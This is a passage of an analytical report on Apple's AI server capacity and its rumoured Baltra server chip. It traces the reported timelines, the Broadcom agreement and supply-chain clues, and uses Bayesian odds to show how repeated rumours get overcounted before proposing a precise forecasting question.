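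Memory speed adds to the problem. Hardware Compass' *Kiszivárgott az Apple M5 chipes szerverének fotója* (2026) gives the M5's as 153.6 gigabytes a second, about a 48th of an Ironwood TPU's. If the leaked server has 32 such chips, then together they read:

32 × 153.6 ≈ 4,900 GB/s

That is two-thirds of what a single Ironwood reads, before counting the time lost to communication between the chips. A server like this could work well for a small model with many users, since each chip could hold its own copy. It would be a poor choice for a model with more than a trillion weights, even if it had no other work.

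Apple's organisation makes it harder to use the spare capacity. According to 9to5Mac, teams at Apple run separate systems and can't use each other's idle servers. Igor Naverniouk, a former Apple engineer, told The Information that technology choices at Apple are "siloed", whereas everyone at Google uses "the same supercomputer" (quoted in AppleInsider). PCC's security probably makes sharing harder still, because its nodes run only approved software and, according to MacRumors, take longer to update than other servers.

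If demand in the busiest hour is four times the 10 per cent average, Apple uses 40 per cent of its capacity then, and it needs a further reserve for failures and new features. But this much spare capacity is expensive. If Apple could have kept rented GPUs busy half the time, its own chips, busy 10 per cent of the time, would each do only a fifth as much work relative to a GPU as their speed suggests. In the earlier break-even example, that would lower r from 0.9 to 0.18, well below the 0.34 at which an in-house chip starts to save money. Apple's saving on design costs wouldn't make up for this.

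Renting avoids much of this cost, AppleInsider points out, because Apple can add capacity when demand arrives. The division of work Apple announced in June fits this explanation. Apple kept the models for everyday requests on its own chips, where it reportedly had spare capacity, and rented GPUs for the one model it designed for the hardest tasks. Apple is also reportedly developing a dedicated server chip, code-named Baltra.

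## Apple's Baltra: judging a chip known only from reports

Baltra is the code name of what would be Apple's first processor designed from the start for AI servers. The servers covered in the previous section run on chips that Apple designed for Macs. Apple has not announced Baltra, and nobody has publicly shown one. Public claims about it come from reporters' unnamed sources, analysts' forecasts, and guesses about Apple's dealings with its suppliers.

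### Two years of changing dates

The Information first reported on Baltra in December 2024, citing three people with direct knowledge of the project. One of them said that Apple was working with Broadcom on the chip's networking technology. Apple reportedly expected the chip to be ready for mass production by 2026. The article is paywalled, but two summaries give more details. Apple World Today's *Apple, Broadcom reportedly teaming up for an AI server processor* says that Apple aimed to finish the design within 12 months. TechRadar's *Apple set to build a server chip to service its own AI* says that a team in Israel led the work and that Apple cancelled a Mac chip so the team could focus on it. If that is true, the cancellation is better evidence of Apple's commitment than any target date, because cancelling a product is expensive.

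In May 2025, Bloomberg's *Apple is developing specialized chips for glasses, new Macs, and AI servers* (Gurman, 2025) reported that Apple planned to complete Baltra by 2027 and was considering versions with two, four or eight times as many CPU and GPU cores as the M3 Ultra, then its largest Mac chip. Apple declined to comment. Gurman had his own sources for the project but cited The Information for Broadcom's role, so his story only partly confirms The Information's earlier report. The 2027 date may not mean a delay, because "by 2027" can mean before or during 2027, and completing a project can include more than getting a chip ready for production.

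The next forecast came in January 2026, when the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo wrote that he expected Apple's "self-developed AI server chips" to enter mass production in the second half of 2026. His post is quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new AI server chips are reportedly coming this year*. Kuo may have had new information from suppliers, but anyone who had read the first report could have reached about the same date by adding some months for testing to the design's due date of December 2025.

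In July 2026, The Information reported that Apple had talked with bankers about buying chip companies and had asked start-ups whether they would sell, because its own AI servers were performing poorly. Baltra had been due to ship in 2026 but was late, according to MacRumors' summary of the article, *Apple Reportedly Looking to Acquire AI Chip Companies* (2026). A few days later, a broker's note listed in Reportify's *The Right Chips For the AI Job* (2026) put Apple's "first ASIC" in the first half of 2027 and a second generation in 2028. The listing doesn't name Baltra, but no other reported Apple chip fits the description as well.

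Apple's talks with start-ups could mean that it doubts Baltra, since a company that trusts its own design has less reason to look for another. But Apple may mainly want engineers. It bought the chip designer PA Semi for $278 million in 2008, and MacRumors traces Apple's current processors to that purchase. A deal made now would probably not produce a server chip for years.

There seems to have been no public report since July that Apple has begun making or using Baltra. In November, MacRumors' *Apple Explores Using Light to Move Data Between Server Chips* (2026) reported the most recent clue, a job advertisement for a manager to take optical links between Apple's server chips from concept to mass production. Someone hired in late 2026 to work on a concept is more likely to be working on a later chip than on Baltra.

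Baltra therefore has no confirmed stage on the deployment ladder. If the broker's date is right, Apple has probably taped out the design and may be testing samples, because the first chips take about six months to come back from the foundry. That would put Baltra at stage one or two, but this inference rests on a forecast. Photographs of what is probably an M5 server leaked in August, but none of a Baltra server have surfaced. The lack of photographs is only weak evidence against volume production, since Google kept its first TPU secret for a year.

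### Apple's other server chips

Apple reportedly has at least three other server projects, and news about one of them can easily pass for news about Baltra.

| Project | Who would use it | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|
| Server chip based on the M5 Ultra | Apple | Soon, as of July 2026 |
| Baltra | Apple | First half of 2027, if it is the "first ASIC" in the broker's note |
| Server chip based on the M7 Ultra | Apple | Not before 2029 |
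| Server built around the M8 Ultra | Businesses that buy it from Apple | 2029 |

The first and third rows come from Bloomberg, as relayed by MacRumors and by Engadget's *Apple is reportedly shopping for AI chip companies*. The report of an M8 Ultra server comes from a September 2026 article in The Information. The News International's *Apple plans AI servers with M8 ultra chips and Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Apple was discussing using NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's chip-to-chip network, to connect the chips. Li (2026), in *Apple's AI ambitions are outgrowing the Mac*, describes the plan as a return to the market for business servers. Sales of M8 Ultra servers would not be evidence that Baltra exists.

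A Russian news site conflated the two projects within a day. Its headline, *Серверные процессоры Apple Baltra могут получит поддержку Nvidia NVLink Fusion* (MPAK, 2026), translates roughly as "Apple Baltra server processors may get support for Nvidia NVLink Fusion". A reader who searched for Baltra that week would have found an apparent new partner for the chip.

Kuo's forecast is ambiguous for the same reason. A server chip based on the M5 Ultra would also count as a "self-developed AI server chip", and Bloomberg's timing for it fits the second half of 2026 better than Baltra's does. If Apple did start mass production on Kuo's schedule, the chip could have been the M5 Ultra-based one rather than Baltra.

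The Mac-based chips also make it easier for Apple to drop Baltra. Bloomberg's sources expect the M7 Ultra to support up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, about twice the M5 Ultra's limit. One M7 Ultra or two M5 Ultras together could hold the 1.2-terabyte model reportedly behind the new Siri. Whether the chips could run the model fast enough depends on memory speed, which these reports don't include.

### The Broadcom agreement

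In July 2026, Apple and Broadcom announced an agreement. The companies' own statements fit another reading at least as well as they fit Baltra, though many people took the agreement as confirmation of the chip.

Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 6 July, describes the agreement in one sentence. Broadcom will develop and supply "custom ASIC silicon products for use in multiple generations of Apple products" through 2031. An ASIC is any chip designed for a specific job, so the term covers both AI accelerators and the chip that runs a phone's touchscreen. The filing doesn't mention AI, servers or datacenters.

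Two days later, Apple (2026) put the value at more than $30 billion and the volume at more than 15 billion US-made chips. Its press release lists wireless technology and radio-frequency components, including the filters that separate a phone's signals. Broadcom will make these products in Fort Collins, Colorado, where it will spend $1.5 billion on its factory. The release also mentions "custom silicon components" without specifying what they are for.

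If the whole sum pays for those 15 billion chips, the average price is $2, which is plausible for a radio filter and thousands of times too low for an AI accelerator. But an average can hide a small number of expensive chips. Suppose the radio and wireless parts cost $1.60 each:

15 billion × $1.60 = $24 billion

The remaining $6 billion would buy 500,000 accelerators at $12,000 each, the price Google pays for an Ironwood. They would add about 0.003 per cent to the number of chips. The two published totals therefore show what most of the parts are, but they don't rule out a large AI order.

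Analysts disagreed about the agreement. Reuters' *Broadcom secures role as key Apple supplier with chip deal through 2031* (2026) treated it mainly as relief for investors who had feared Apple would replace Broadcom's parts with its own. Morningstar's *Apple*, a stock note, called the custom chips "likely for artificial intelligence" and expected them to help Apple put its own chips in the datacenters behind Private Cloud Compute. In TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– Apple's Chip Strategy Shift*, an analyst rejected the AI explanation as "too obvious to be true" and thought Apple mostly wanted the output of Fort Collins. Neither side cites evidence beyond the two statements and general views about Apple's strategy.

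Broadcom's earlier filing on Google slightly favours the radio reading. On 6 April, in another *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Broadcom named Google's "custom Tensor Processing Units" and the "AI racks" that would hold its networking parts. It also put Anthropic's share of the computing capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts. Broadcom is clearly willing to describe an AI contract when the customer allows it. But Google advertises its TPUs, while Apple keeps unreleased products secret, so Broadcom might have used vague wording even if it was describing Baltra.

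Headlines were less careful. *Apple Commits $30 Billion To Broadcom For The Secretive Baltra ASIC* (Saleem, 2026) gave the unannounced chip more prominence than the radio components that Apple had named. A week later, MacRumors mentioned the 2024 report of a joint AI server chip and wrote that Broadcom had "confirmed" in a filing that the companies had extended that partnership. In the filing, Broadcom confirmed only that the two companies would keep working together, as they have for decades.

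### Packaging, samples and unnamed customers

For Amazon's Trainium2, a forecast of packaging output came closer to the true number than satellite images did. The same method works badly for Apple because the packaging capacity it reserves at TSMC can also serve Mac chips, some of which join several dies in one package. An increase in Apple's orders might mean that Baltra is coming, or that more Mac models will use such packages. An analyst would need to know which product each wafer is for to tell which explanation is right.

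Apple's size makes Baltra orders even harder to detect. TechInsights puts its spending on semiconductors at over $80 billion a year. If Baltra cost $5,000 to make, roughly what Ironwood costs, 200,000 chips would cost $1 billion, or a little over 1 per cent of that annual total. Ordinary changes in iPhone sales could shift Apple's chip spending enough to hide an order of that size.

Reports of glass substrate samples are even weaker evidence. A substrate is the base that carries the dies and connects them to the circuit board. Glass stays flatter than the usual materials under a very large package, so it would suit a big server chip. But suppliers send samples for testing, and the customer may reject them, choose another supplier or save the idea for a later product. Engineers can also test a substrate with dummy dies, so the samples don't show that a working Baltra exists.

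Broadcom's earnings calls have provided another possible clue. In June 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Hock Tan discussed Meta's orders, then said two other custom-chip customers had placed orders worth $6 billion and that he expected shipments to them to begin in late 2026. The date matches Baltra's original schedule, but nothing in those remarks links either customer to Apple, and several other companies want such chips.

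Baltra could reach volume production with little effect on Broadcom's accounts, so even a complete list of Broadcom's customers might not show most of the chip's cost. Google buys finished TPUs through Broadcom, but the first report suggested that Broadcom supplies only networking technology for Baltra. If so, Apple could order the processors directly from TSMC, as it does for its other main chips.

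### How one forecast became several

Besides mass production, Kuo forecast in his January post that Apple's own datacenters would "begin construction and operation in 2027". He doesn't name Baltra in the quoted post or promise that those datacenters will contain the new chips.

Other writers made connections that Kuo had not. AppleInsider reported that Apple would mass-produce the chips in 2026 and fill its new datacenters with them in 2027. On the technology site Wccftech, Sohail identified the chips as Baltra and rated the rumour 60 per cent plausible. 9to5Mac's headline described the chips as "reportedly coming this year", although Kuo had forecast only that mass production would begin in 2026.

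Each of these changes is a reasonable guess, but together they turn a forecast about unnamed chips into a schedule for a named one, with dates for stages three and five. Someone who then searched for Baltra would find several articles that seem to agree, but all of them are based on one post. Microsoft and Tesla also had gaps between announcement and use, but those companies made the announcements themselves.

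### How much repeated reports should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a clue should change someone's mind. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if true ÷ chance of the clue if false)

Suppose a reader initially gives a 30 per cent chance to the claim that Apple will have deployed Baltra at scale by the end of 2027. The initial odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. An analyst then forecasts mass production, and the reader judges this forecast twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. These numbers are illustrative.

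0.43 × 2 ≈ 0.86, which is a probability of 46 per cent

Now suppose the reader finds the forecast in five articles and treats them as five independent clues:

0.43 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 13.7, which is a probability of 93 per cent

The second answer is wrong because a website would rewrite a well-known analyst's post whether or not the chip was coming. A pure retelling therefore has a likelihood ratio of one and should leave the odds unchanged. The ratio should be slightly higher if the writer did some checking. If each of the four extra articles were 1.1 times as likely when deployment was coming as when it was not, the probability of deployment would be 56 per cent.

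Repeated bad news can be overcounted too. If the July report of a delay was half as likely with timely deployment as without it, it should lower the reader's estimate of timely deployment from 46 per cent back to 30. A reader who counted five copies of that report as separate evidence would end up below 3 per cent.

The packaging clue barely changes the estimate, because Apple could also have reserved the capacity for Macs. If the chance of Apple reserving it was 95 per cent with Baltra planned and 85 per cent without, the likelihood ratio is only 1.12, which raises an estimate of 30 per cent to about 32 per cent.

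Reporting on Baltra comes from at most four separate sources: The Information, Bloomberg, Kuo and the broker's checks. These may overlap, since reporters and analysts often talk to the same people at suppliers. Together they make it very likely that Apple has been developing a server chip. They are much weaker evidence of deployment, because a company can spend years on a chip and then cancel it, and the reports before the cancellation would have been much the same.

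### What would settle the question

The table ranks possible evidence from strongest to weakest, judged by how far up the deployment ladder it would place Baltra.

| Evidence | Stage it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Apple names the chip and publishes the share of requests it handles | 7 | How Apple measured the share |
| Apple names the chip and states that it answers users' requests | 6 | How many there are |
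| A live server attests to a software release that supports only the new machine | 6 | How many there are |
| A supplier reports revenue from the chip | 3 or 4 | Whether Apple has installed it |
| Apple's published server software names a new type of machine with a chip that no Mac uses | 2; later stages likely | Whether any are running |
| A laboratory takes one apart | 2 | Whether it came from a prototype |
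| Another report from unnamed sources | None by itself | Everything above |

Apple may never use the code name Baltra in public, since it usually sells chips under other names. It might announce only a new "Apple silicon" server, and outsiders would then have to match the description to the code name.

The published software is the most likely of these to appear first, as it did for the M5 machine. But software probably can't show whether Baltra is a new design or several Mac dies joined together, or whether it uses high-bandwidth memory. A teardown would show both, though it ranks low as evidence of deployment.

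### Wording a forecast

"Will Apple deploy Baltra at scale by 2027?" is a poor forecasting question. People could disagree afterwards about the chip, the deadline and the meaning of "deploy". A better version would be:

> Will at least 50,000 processors that Apple designed for servers, and does not sell in any Mac, be handling users' requests in datacenters by 31 December 2027?

This wording identifies the chip by its purpose, so it still applies if Apple changes the name. It excludes the M5 Ultra, M7 Ultra and M8 Ultra servers as long as the same packages also go into Macs. It also requires stage six, so processors in warehouses or on test racks don't count. The rules should specify that one processor means one package, however many dies it contains.

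The threshold of 50,000 is a judgment call: it is close to the break-even number for a $1 billion design in the earlier example, and too large for a trial. The share of Private Cloud Compute requests that Baltra handles would be closer to what most people mean by "at scale", but only Apple could measure it, and the result would depend on whether the total included requests handled on Nvidia chips in Google's datacenters.

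The rules also need to specify what evidence counts. Apple's statements, its published software and suppliers' filings should count, though the software alone can't establish a number. Press estimates should count only if two outlets have separate sources. Judges should wait until April 2028 to decide, because Apple allows itself 90 days to publish software after logging it.

A forecasting question also needs a rule for what happens if Apple stays silent. If silence counts as "no", a forecaster has to estimate both the chance of deployment and the chance that anyone could prove it. With a 40 per cent chance of deployment and a 50 per cent chance of public proof if it happens, the right forecast is 20 per cent, which is only half the chance of deployment.

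One remedy is to also ask whether Apple's published server software will refer to a machine with such a chip by the same date. A "yes" wouldn't prove deployment at scale, but outsiders could check it.
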